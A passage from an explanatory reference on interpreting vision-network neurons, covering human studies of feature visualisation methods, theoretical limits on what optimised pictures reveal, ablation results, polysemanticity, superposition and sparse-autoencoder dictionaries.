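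The study also produced a public dataset of more than 130,000 human responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. It suggested training a model on these data to estimate how interpretable a person would find a neuron, which researchers could then use to train networks for interpretability directly. As a first step, the study tested two simple ideas, that a neuron might be easier to understand if its activation has one clear peak in the image, or if it activates rarely. Neither property had a meaningful relation to how well people did.

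*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four measures that a program computes by turning a neuron's example images into a representation of their meaning. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see what the examples have in common, and "polysemanticity" measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. "Similarity" compares the concepts of different neurons, and "redundancy" measures how much a set of concepts repeats itself. User studies tested the first three against human perception.

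Such a substitute makes it practical to rate every neuron in a network, which no panel of people could do. But it estimates how coherent a neuron's examples look, and a neuron with very coherent examples can still be misnamed. The ambiguous photographs for 4b:409, for example, would probably score well on clarity.

### Fixing the strength of the waves

People may also have learned little because the pictures were poor. Since 2023, several groups have tried to make better ones, mainly for newer networks on which the 2017 method works badly.

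Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, traced the problem to high frequencies. When they applied the 2017 method, which boosts low frequencies, to a vision transformer, the pictures still had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, stops the optimiser from changing that energy.

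Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. The Fourier transform writes the two together as

z = r · e^(iφ).

MACO sets every r to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the program change only φ, so the picture has the balance of coarse and fine detail of an average photograph, whatever the neuron responds to. MACO has no penalty and no λ to tune, and the program adjusts half as many numbers. Fel and his co-authors chose phase because earlier experiments on vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. For robustness, the program crops the image at random and adds noise at each step.

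One study compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 output classes in three networks, using scores that need no human judge. The scores included how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class in a picture. For pictures from a residual network, the six classifiers were right between 82% and 97% of the time with MACO and between 20% and 64% with the older method. MACO's pictures were also closer to real photographs of the class.

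Fel and colleagues also tested a third network, where removing the cropping and noise raised the picture's class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the picture less like real photographs. A picture that a person can read is therefore not the one that the network responds to most. They say that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an informative picture may have to look unnatural.

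The human study of MACO used the task with covered photographs and had 174 online participants. Both versions of MACO, with and without a mask that hides the unimportant parts of the picture, helped people choose correctly more often than the 2017 method did. The 2017 method was not significantly better than no picture. This is stronger evidence for MACO than its automatic scores, but the study had no group that saw dataset examples. It also tested only output neurons, which already have the names of their classes, while circuit researchers need pictures of the neurons between the input and the output.

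### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from about 50 reference images, either photographs of a class or the image patches that activate a neuron most. Instead of maximising an activation, it optimises a new image until the activations it produces in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

Suppose that one channel has activations of 5, 1, 3 and 0 at four positions in the generated image. In the reference images, the sorted activations average 4, 1, 0 and 0. The program gives the largest reference value to the position with the largest activation, the second largest to the next, and so on, which makes the targets 4, 0, 1 and 0. The error is the mean squared difference,

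(1² + 1² + 2² + 0²) / 4 = 1.5,

and the program changes the image to reduce it. Older methods often fill the frame with copies of an eye because every copy adds activation. Under VITAL the extra copies increase the error, since photographs of animals rarely contain so many eyes.

For a neuron inside the network, the program first multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to that neuron. If many bird photographs contain grass, for example, the grass activates some channels in all of them. A beak detector does not use those channels, so the weighting should keep grass out of its picture.

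A 50-layer residual network correctly classified 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures and 69% of real photographs, but only 13% of MACO's pictures. Görgün and colleagues also compared how strongly pictures and photographs activate 90 neurons in the residual network. On average, the pictures from MACO and the 2017 method activated these neurons less than the 50 most activating photographs did, although both methods are designed to maximise activation. VITAL's pictures activated them slightly more than the photographs did.

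Fifty-eight volunteers rated how well a picture matched a class name and how well it matched the image patches that activate a neuron. They also described a picture in their own words. VITAL did better than the other methods on all three tasks. The second task favours VITAL because it generates its pictures from the statistics of such patches. The free descriptions are more convincing because participants had no hint of the answer, but they covered only output classes.

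A further 42 people did the task with covered photographs. For nine neurons inside the network, they chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Zimmermann and his colleagues had found 68% for the 2017 method, so the questions here must have been much easier, or the neurons clearer. Görgün and her colleagues report accuracies only for generated pictures, so it is impossible to tell how close to 95% people would have come with photographs, or with no pictures to guide them.

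Part of the original argument for feature visualisation also does not apply to VITAL. It would build its picture of 4b:409 from the statistics of dogs' heads, so the picture could be ambiguous in the same way as the photographs. The relevance weights should reduce this risk, but the conclusion then depends on the weights as much as on the picture.

### A learned distribution in place of penalties

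Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and replace hand-chosen penalties with a model of what natural images look like. They point out that an image x which maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R the penalty, is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x) − λR(x)).

The penalty thus acts as a crude assumption about which images are natural. With total variation, for instance, the assumption is that smooth images are more natural than rough ones. Zhou and his co-authors use a diffusion model instead, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. If p(x) is the distribution of images it has learned, they draw samples from

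q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

An invented example with three kinds of image shows the effect:

| Kind of image | Share under p | Activation | Share under q, β = 1 | Share under q, β = 2 |
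|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without the feature | 90% | 0 | 51% | 9% |
| Photographs with the feature | 9% | 2 | 38% | 50% |
| Strange images with extreme activation | 1% | 3 | 11% | 41% |

A search for the maximum would return only the strange images. Sampling with β = 2 mostly returns images that contain the feature, and half of all samples are ordinary photographs. At higher values of β, the strange images dominate the samples, so someone still has to choose β.

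The program generates an image with the diffusion model and, at each step, adjusts it slightly along the gradient of the activation. This raises the old concern that some details in the picture come only from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, and visualised features rather than single neurons. The features were learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. In a blinded pilot study, four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures for each of 100 features, described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The human scores averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95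 for an earlier method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. The AI raters also preferred the new method, and the raters' descriptions of its pictures agreed slightly more with one another.

The study used only four raters, and it measured how clear they found the pictures, not how well they could predict the feature's response. A diffusion model can make a clear picture of almost anything, so a clearer picture may not improve people's predictions. The raters also did not score dataset examples. MACO, VITAL and this method have all improved on older generated pictures in tests with human viewers, but none of the three studies reports whether their pictures would also beat the photographs that won in 2020.

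### Testing names as names

People who use the pictures as names can object that these tasks measure the wrong thing. In each task, participants consider one neuron at a time, with the references in full view, and move on after a few seconds. A circuit researcher has to keep track of hundreds of neurons for weeks, and accuracy on pairs of photographs doesn't measure how much the pictures help with that. Borowski and her colleagues describe their task as only one way to measure how informative an explanation is.

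The objection is fair when pictures serve as memory aids or as a source of hypotheses. It is weaker when a researcher uses a picture to interpret a weight, because the tasks measure roughly the knowledge needed to do that. It also gives no reason to prefer optimised pictures to other thumbnails. A photograph of a dog can mark a neuron's place in a diagram just as well, and photographs were more informative than optimised pictures when participants had only one image.

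An experiment on names would have to give people a circuit and some work to do on it. Participants could receive the same diagram of several dozen neurons, chosen at random from a network, with the neurons labelled in different ways:

- index numbers only
- one optimised picture per neuron
- one dataset example per neuron
- both images
- a short written phrase
- optimised pictures shuffled among the neurons, so that most of them are wrong.

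The participants would then have to find the neuron whose removal makes the network misclassify animals that face right, or predict which errors will increase when the experimenter deletes a given connection. Running the edited network shows which answers are correct, as it did for the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun. The experimenter would record how long people take, how often their predictions are right, how confident they are, and how many neurons they still recognise a week later.

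If the group with optimised pictures beat the group with index numbers but only matched the group with photographs, names would be useful but optimisation would add little. The shuffled pictures would test McDermott's warning about suggestive names. People given them should notice that the weights make no sense. If they instead gave explanations as quickly and confidently as everyone else, the pictures in published diagrams would deserve much less trust.

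## Measurements and proofs on whether the pictures reflect ordinary behaviour

The experiments with people don't show whether the poor results came from the viewers or the pictures. An optimised image looks unlike anything in the training data, so a network might process it differently from a photograph. Even a perfect viewer would then learn little about what the neuron normally does. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) quotes a warning on this point from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Leavitt and Morcos accepted that the pictures may help build intuition, but thought that they encourage three doubtful assumptions: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that its behaviour is representative of the whole network's.

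### The path through the network

Photographs of cats have paws and fur in common, so they should activate some of the same neurons in the layers leading to the cat output. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good picture of that output should activate those neurons too. They tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron corresponds to one labelled class, so what it should detect is known. They made the pictures with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

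To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks at the order in which each image activates the neurons of a layer, from weakest to strongest. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For every layer, they calculated it for

- two photographs of the same class (s_same)
- two photographs of different classes (s_diff)
- a photograph and the optimised picture for its class (s_pic).

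They then rescaled the last figure:

score = (s_pic − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. If the correlation were 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.23 between a cat photograph and the cat picture, the score would be (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or 0.1.

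Averaged over classes, the score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers with scores near 0, the picture for cats differed from cat photographs about as much as photographs of pizzas or flowers did. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The researchers would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers, since a useful picture need not have natural edges and textures. But the difference extends to layers whose neurons respond to parts of objects, and the researchers conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

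A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar images would give the same result, so the researchers recalculated the two reference values with photographs from other collections. One collection has the same classes as ImageNet, the labelled photographs these classifiers are trained on, but is harder to classify. The other contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to one another than the optimised pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although the optimised pictures may be much stranger than the photographs in either collection.

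This is good evidence about pictures of output classes, but it is less informative about the neurons in circuit diagrams, most of which are inside the network. A picture of the output for cats passes through many layers where its activations can diverge from those of cat photographs. A curve detector in mixed3b has only a few layers before it, and the researchers who studied it could also check its picture against drawings and weights. The correlation also counts every neuron in a layer equally, so a picture could activate the neurons for paws just as a cat does and still score near 0 if hundreds of neurons for texture and background responded differently.

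A high score would not prove a picture right either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. If a neuron responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the test and still suggest the wrong name. Dataset examples pass automatically, because they are photographs. VITAL would probably also score well, because it matches the statistics of reference photographs in several layers.

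### Neurons that no photograph activates

Feature visualisation can produce a picture for a neuron that has no ordinary behaviour for the picture to reflect. Geirhos and colleagues call a unit silent if no image in the training set activates it. The optimiser can still find an image that activates such a unit, because it can search outside the range of natural images.

The picture of a silent unit is accurate only in that the pattern does activate the unit. A researcher who named the unit after the pattern and drew the unit in a circuit would be describing a computation that never happens on the training photographs. Researchers can easily avoid this mistake by recording the unit's activations on a large set of photographs and seeing that they are all zero.

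### Stronger than a photograph

Many neurons respond to photographs but far more strongly to the optimised picture. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied this in a model whose results can be partly checked against neuroscience. TRIBE v2 uses features from a video network to predict how a person's brain will respond in a scanner, at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Bladon and Bent generated still images that raise one region's predicted response above the average for the rest of the cortex, doing this five times for each of seven visual regions.

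For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces more than to other objects, every run produced facial features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines. The best image had a predicted response of 0.339, on a scale where 0 is roughly the average. A portrait photograph reached only 0.080, although it is much easier to recognise as a face. When the optimiser could also use colour, it added fine texture over the face and raised the response only to 0.343.

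The image therefore indicated the right category but was not a typical example of it. The result for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, would be harder to use for naming the region. All five runs produced parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent decline to call them scenes or architecture. A researcher who did not already know the region's role might have named it a line detector. However, these results are a model's predictions, not brain recordings, and the comparison for faces used only one photograph and one line drawing.

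Researchers disagree about how often optimised pictures activate neurons in image classifiers more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues found that the pictures produced much higher activations in a 50-layer residual network. Görgün and her colleagues found that, in the same type of network, pictures from the 2017 method activated neurons less on average than the 50 most activating photographs did. The two groups may have used different layers or regularisers. A picture alone doesn't show how its activation compares with those from photographs, so a diagram would be more useful if it gave both activation values.

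### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a viewer could infer from a perfect picture. They treat a neuron as a function f that maps an image x to an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, f_max and f_min. This is more information than a circuit diagram usually gives, and the setup assumes that the optimiser has found the true extremes. The viewer may then use any rule to predict f(x) for new images.

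A rule that ignores both images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for several broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. Given any rule and any function f in the class, there is another function f′ in the class with the same two extreme images and activations, but for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

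Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both f₁ and f₂ reach their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a viewer gets the same information about both. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction the viewer makes for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. If x is the share of a dog's head that is visible, f₁ does not respond to half a head, while f₂ responds to it as strongly as to a whole one, yet both have the same picture. A small network of ordinary neurons can compute either function.

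The proofs cover predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The answers depend on what the viewer already knows about the function:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the extremes guarantee a prediction of f(x)? | Can they guarantee whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
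| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the error on some set of data | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere or is straight) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
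| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the proofs do not rule out a slightly better guarantee than the midpoint rule gives, with a maximum error of a quarter of the range instead of half.

The result for linear functions with several inputs differs from the first example in this reference, where feature visualisation recovered a linear neuron's weights perfectly, because the two put different limits on the image. If each input can vary between 0 and 1, the neurons 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 6x₁ + x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 7 at (1, 1), although their activations at (1, 0) are 3 and 6. But if the image must have length 1, as in the earlier example, the picture for the first neuron is (0.6, 0.8) and its activation is 5. Multiplying the picture by the activation gives the weights, 3 and 4, which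 determine every other activation. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help with linear functions in this way. No comparable method is available for deep neurons in general.

The theorems imply that for any neuron a viewer predicts well, there could be another with the same picture that the viewer predicts badly. They do not imply that viewers are wrong about most neurons, so the researchers see no contradiction with the experiments on covered photographs, in which people did better than chance on real neurons. Training on photographs may tend to produce neurons that behave as people expect, but nobody has shown this, and a viewer cannot know in advance whether a picture belongs to such a neuron.

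Two of the definitions also make the results less damaging than they appear in the table. The row on trained networks allows any training data, including data chosen to produce the awkward function f′, so it is not specifically about networks trained on photographs. And a rule fails if it is badly wrong about one possible image, even one that looks like noise. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis, but reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions rather than complicated ones that training would never produce.

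Adding dataset examples doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can share their ten highest peaks and differ everywhere else. Adding the weights does solve it in principle, since anyone who has all of them can calculate f(x). So the theorems limit what someone can conclude from pictures alone, and they give circuit researchers a reason to use the weights as evidence for a neuron's name, as well as using the name to interpret the weights.

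### Penalties chosen by eye

The pictures also depend on researchers' choices. An essay on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, also titled *Feature Visualization* like the 2017 article, distinguishes two kinds of adjustment. A program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, while researchers adjust the program and keep the changes that make the pictures easier for people to understand. The essay compares the researchers to a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant. If researchers choose a method because its pictures make sense, those pictures are poor evidence that the network's neurons make sense.

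The clearest case is the suppression of high-frequency patterns, which neurons respond to strongly but people cannot interpret. Nobody has conclusively shown that photographs lack these patterns or that classifiers don't use them. The essay concludes that the finished picture shows the most intelligible part of what a neuron does, and perhaps only that part.

Bladon and Bent made two small choices of this kind. They set their frequency penalty to the lowest strength that visibly suppressed the unwanted texture. In their display of 35 images, they replaced one of the five images for the face area with the clearest face their program had ever produced. They disclose both decisions, and neither is improper in an exploratory study. But a reader who saw only the display would overestimate how reliably the method produces a clear face.

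The criticism applies more strongly to general claims, such as that a network's neurons are interpretable, than to the claim that one neuron detects snouts and another wheels. If a researcher uses the same penalties for both neurons, the penalties cannot explain why the two pictures differ. Bladon and Bent used identical settings for all seven brain regions and attribute the differences between the images to the choice of region. Tuning also does not always produce meaningful pictures. Hilton and his colleagues tried many settings on their CoinRun network and still got little more than clouds of colour.

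To test the pictures properly, a researcher could fix all the visualisation settings using one group of neurons, produce pictures for a second group, write down what each picture predicts, and only then measure the second group's responses to new images. The work on curve detectors came fairly close to this when it used drawings with controlled angles and radii to test hypotheses suggested by optimised pictures.

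This is also roughly what the method's main critics recommend. In their 2024 conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues say feature visualisation is best suited to exploring and forming hypotheses, and unsuited to confirming them. In the paper itself, they call the pictures a useful tool for analysing the inside of a network and hope their criticism will lead to more reliable ones. They suggest building networks with more structure, to allow stronger guarantees, or moving away from maximising activations altogether. Their advice is stricter for an outside auditor, such as a regulator, because they show that someone can alter a network so that its pictures no longer match its behaviour on photographs.

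### Where a neuron's output goes

Even if a picture is a faithful guide to everything that activates a neuron, it doesn't show what the neuron affects. Lehky and Sejnowski argued in 1988 that a cell's function depends on its projective field, the set of later cells it affects, as well as on its receptive field. They had trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its hidden neurons looked like detectors of bars or edges when tested with simple stimuli, but they helped the network measure curvature.

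Similarly, a picture of a colour-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 would show a patch of colour, but not that the neuron inhibits the black-and-white detectors in the next layer and so helps the network to recognise an absence of colour. Circuit researchers can discover this because they read the outgoing weights as well as the incoming ones, as they did for the curve detectors. This criticism of pictures therefore does not apply to circuit analysis, provided that the researchers check where the neuron's output goes.

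Weights show where the output goes but not how much the network depends on it. Morcos had tested this with other colleagues in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by ablation, which means removing neurons and measuring the effect on accuracy. They wanted to know whether neurons with a clear preference for one class matter more than others. For each neuron, they calculated

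selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 for its favourite class and 2 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Removing neurons with no obvious preference could harm accuracy as much as removing highly selective ones. The group also found that networks which had merely memorised their training images depended more on single neurons than networks which performed well on new images. Both results are reasons not to assume that the neurons with the neatest descriptions contribute most to a network's performance.

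These results do not show that neurons with good names are unimportant, because being selective is different from being nameable. Curves occur in photographs of nearly every class, so a curve detector would have low selectivity even though its name is one of the best supported in the field. Overall accuracy can also hide specific damage. If a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes gets 70% of each right, and removing one neuron cuts its accuracy on just one class to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.07 percentage points.

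*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, reported damage of this kind. It confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found that selectivity helps to predict the effect on individual classes. This agrees with the CoinRun experiment, in which editing the buzzsaw feature greatly increased failures from buzzsaws and hardly affected other failures. A name should therefore lead to a prediction about which errors will increase, and overall accuracy is too blunt a measure to test that prediction. The ablations also suggest that researchers who name only the neurons with clear preferences will leave out much of what the network uses.

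## Neurons with several meanings, and naming directions instead

No single name fits neuron 4e:55, because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its optimised pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues state that the neuron is not responding to some subtle property that these things share.

"Zoom In" calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge for circuit research because they make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. Suppose that 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, excites a later neuron that responds to both roads and kittens. The weight may be there because cars go with roads, because cats go with kittens,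 or both. It also makes a cat's leg count as evidence for a road, which is probably an accident.

A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. One that responds to dog heads facing left and right, for example, is still detecting dog heads. Neuron 4a:406 seems to respond to curves at three unrelated angles, but the name "tilted circle detector" covers all three. Some neurons that seem polysemantic may therefore only lack a good name, though it is hard to imagine one for 4e:55.

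### More features than neurons

In the car circuit, Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some neurons have several meanings. InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature across dog neurons. The mixing therefore doesn't come from a failure to separate cars from dogs. The researchers call this superposition and think it saves neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

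Superposition is possible because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If each feature is a direction, features interfere least when their directions are perpendicular, and a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). In the 512 dimensions of mixed4b, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, where 0 would be exactly perpendicular.

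Three features in a layer of two neurons make the smallest useful example. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths a, b and c, the layer's activations are h = aA + bB + cC. A later neuron can recover the strength of A by taking the dot product of h with A and replacing a negative result with zero. Because any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, this gives

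max(0, a − 0.5b − 0.5c),

and the same applies to B and C. The unwanted terms are the interference.

| Active features, each with strength 1 | h | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through perfectly, because the interference is negative and the nonlinearity removes it. Two features active together come through at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

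Instead of using the triangle, the network could give A and B perpendicular directions and drop C. Which is better depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on only about 0.03% of inputs, whereas dropping C loses it on 1%. The average squared error is 0.01 if the network drops C and 0.00015 with the triangle, about 66 times less. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's average error rises to 0.56, and dropping C is slightly better at 0.5.

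The example also shows why naming neurons fails under superposition. The first neuron activates most strongly for A and the second for B, so optimised pictures of the two neurons would show A and B. Nothing in either picture would indicate that the layer also stores C.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They invented inputs x with many features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the inputs into fewer numbers and tried to restore them:

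h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Training minimised the squared error, weighting some features more than others. With 20 features and 5 hidden numbers, a network whose features were always active kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them in directions that were no longer perpendicular, at first mostly in pairs pointing in opposite directions. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Networks without the final max(0, ·) never stored extra features, however rare the features were.

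These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition in networks whose true features the researchers knew because they had made them up. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The evidence for InceptionV1 is less direct and consists of cases like the car feature.

### Learning a list of directions

If a layer stores features in superposition, researchers need to find the features' directions to name them. Neurons are still easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, replacing the neurons with mixtures of them. Larger rotations left fewer interpretable units. This is evidence against the idea that any set of directions would be as meaningful as the neurons, but carefully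 chosen directions could still be more meaningful.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons became pure features. The most common attempt to do this is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers first applied widely to language models. It rewrites activations using a long list of learned directions, which researchers call a dictionary. Let a be the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one image position. The encoder calculates a strength for every direction in the dictionary:

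f = max(0, W(a − b) + c).

The decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the learned directions, and b is a constant that the sum starts from. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Without a penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways. The penalty selects descriptions with few active features, whether or not a person could understand those features, on the assumption that the network's own features are also rarely active.

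To visualise a known direction d, only the objective has to change. The program maximises either the dot product of d with the layer's activations or the total that the encoder computes for the corresponding feature before the nonlinearity.

The dot product can mislead when a feature is spread over neurons with other uses. Suppose the car direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) over four dog neurons, and a car activates each of them at 2, giving a dot product of 4. A picture of a dog that activates only one neuron at 10 scores 5, so optimisation would produce the dog. Dividing by the length of the activation vector corrects this, since the car then scores 4/4 = 1 and the dog 5/10 = 0.5.

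### The missing curve detectors

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers of InceptionV1 that the circuit researchers had sorted by hand. Her dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activations because most positions show background, and trained on 5 billion activations. She had to correct the copy of InceptionV1 in the software she used, because small differences in one type of layer significantly changed the network's behaviour.

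Gorton found curve features in the gaps between the ten curve detectors. These features were learned directions of this kind, and other directions matched the known neurons. Like C in the triangle, the features in the gaps were present in the layer but did not appear in the picture of any neuron.

The autoencoder also divided neurons that were hard to name. The circuit researchers had been unable to place neuron 44 of conv2d1 in any family. The autoencoder divided it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts, and edges. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder divided it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector.

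The double-curve neuron 3b:359 did not divide as neatly. Its three main features were two ordinary curve detectors and one that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the choice of penalty affects whether the dictionary seems to contain a double-curve detector.

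Gorton calls her paper a very early report. It gives examples but doesn't estimate how many of the dictionaries' features are clear. In the two deepest of the five layers, she first trained dictionaries on only one branch, a group of neurons that share a convolution size. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so the branch dictionaries must have missed some.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which contain more complex features. Bozoukov's dictionaries had sixteen times as many directions as neurons. Instead of a penalty, he used a rule that keeps only the 32 largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance. This rule and a second change to the training were meant to reduce the number of dead features,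 which rarely or never activate.

Bozoukov found the optimised pictures for these layers very abstract and often hard to interpret on their own. He relied on photographs to make sense of them, and the pictures and photographs agreed more often than not. In one circuit, mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals lead to a single feature in mixed4c, which leads to several dog features in mixed4d. But he describes the mixed4c feature as a detector of animal faces in one passage and of animals near the bottom of the picture in another, which suggests that a learned direction can be as hard to name as a neuron.

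### Do people find directions clearer?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, studied this question with 481 online participants, of whom 392 passed the checks on attention and effort. Their task resembled the one Borowski and colleagues used in 2020. For each neuron or direction, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly and nine contrasting ones as references.

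The researchers started from 80 neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. They did not use a sparse autoencoder. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A as

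A ≈ ZDᵀ,

where the columns of D are the directions, Z contains their strengths, and neither table has any negative entries. One reason was that the neurons in these layers never have negative activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative parts that no activation could match.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
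| ResNet50, with contrasting photographs from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting photographs from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second experiment addresses a flaw in the original task. If every contrasting photograph shows a monkey, a participant can reject the new photograph with a monkey in it without noticing what the neuron responds to. The researchers therefore chose contrasting photographs with the same or related labels as the activating ones, although they think this removed only part of the problem. The same flaw probably raised the scores in the earlier experiments on photographs and neurons.

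If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 76.2% means they knew it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means they knew it in about 70%, which is a real improvement. Scores for directions also rose in deeper layers, while scores for neurons showed no reliable trend. The directions were at least as important to the classifiers' decisions as the neurons were, so the researchers had not simply found directions that were easy to interpret but had little effect on those decisions.

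The choice between neurons and directions also changed which network looked easier to understand. The two classifiers scored about the same with neurons, but ResNet50 did better with directions. Its directions were also spread over more neurons. The researchers measured this for a direction d in a layer of p neurons as

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

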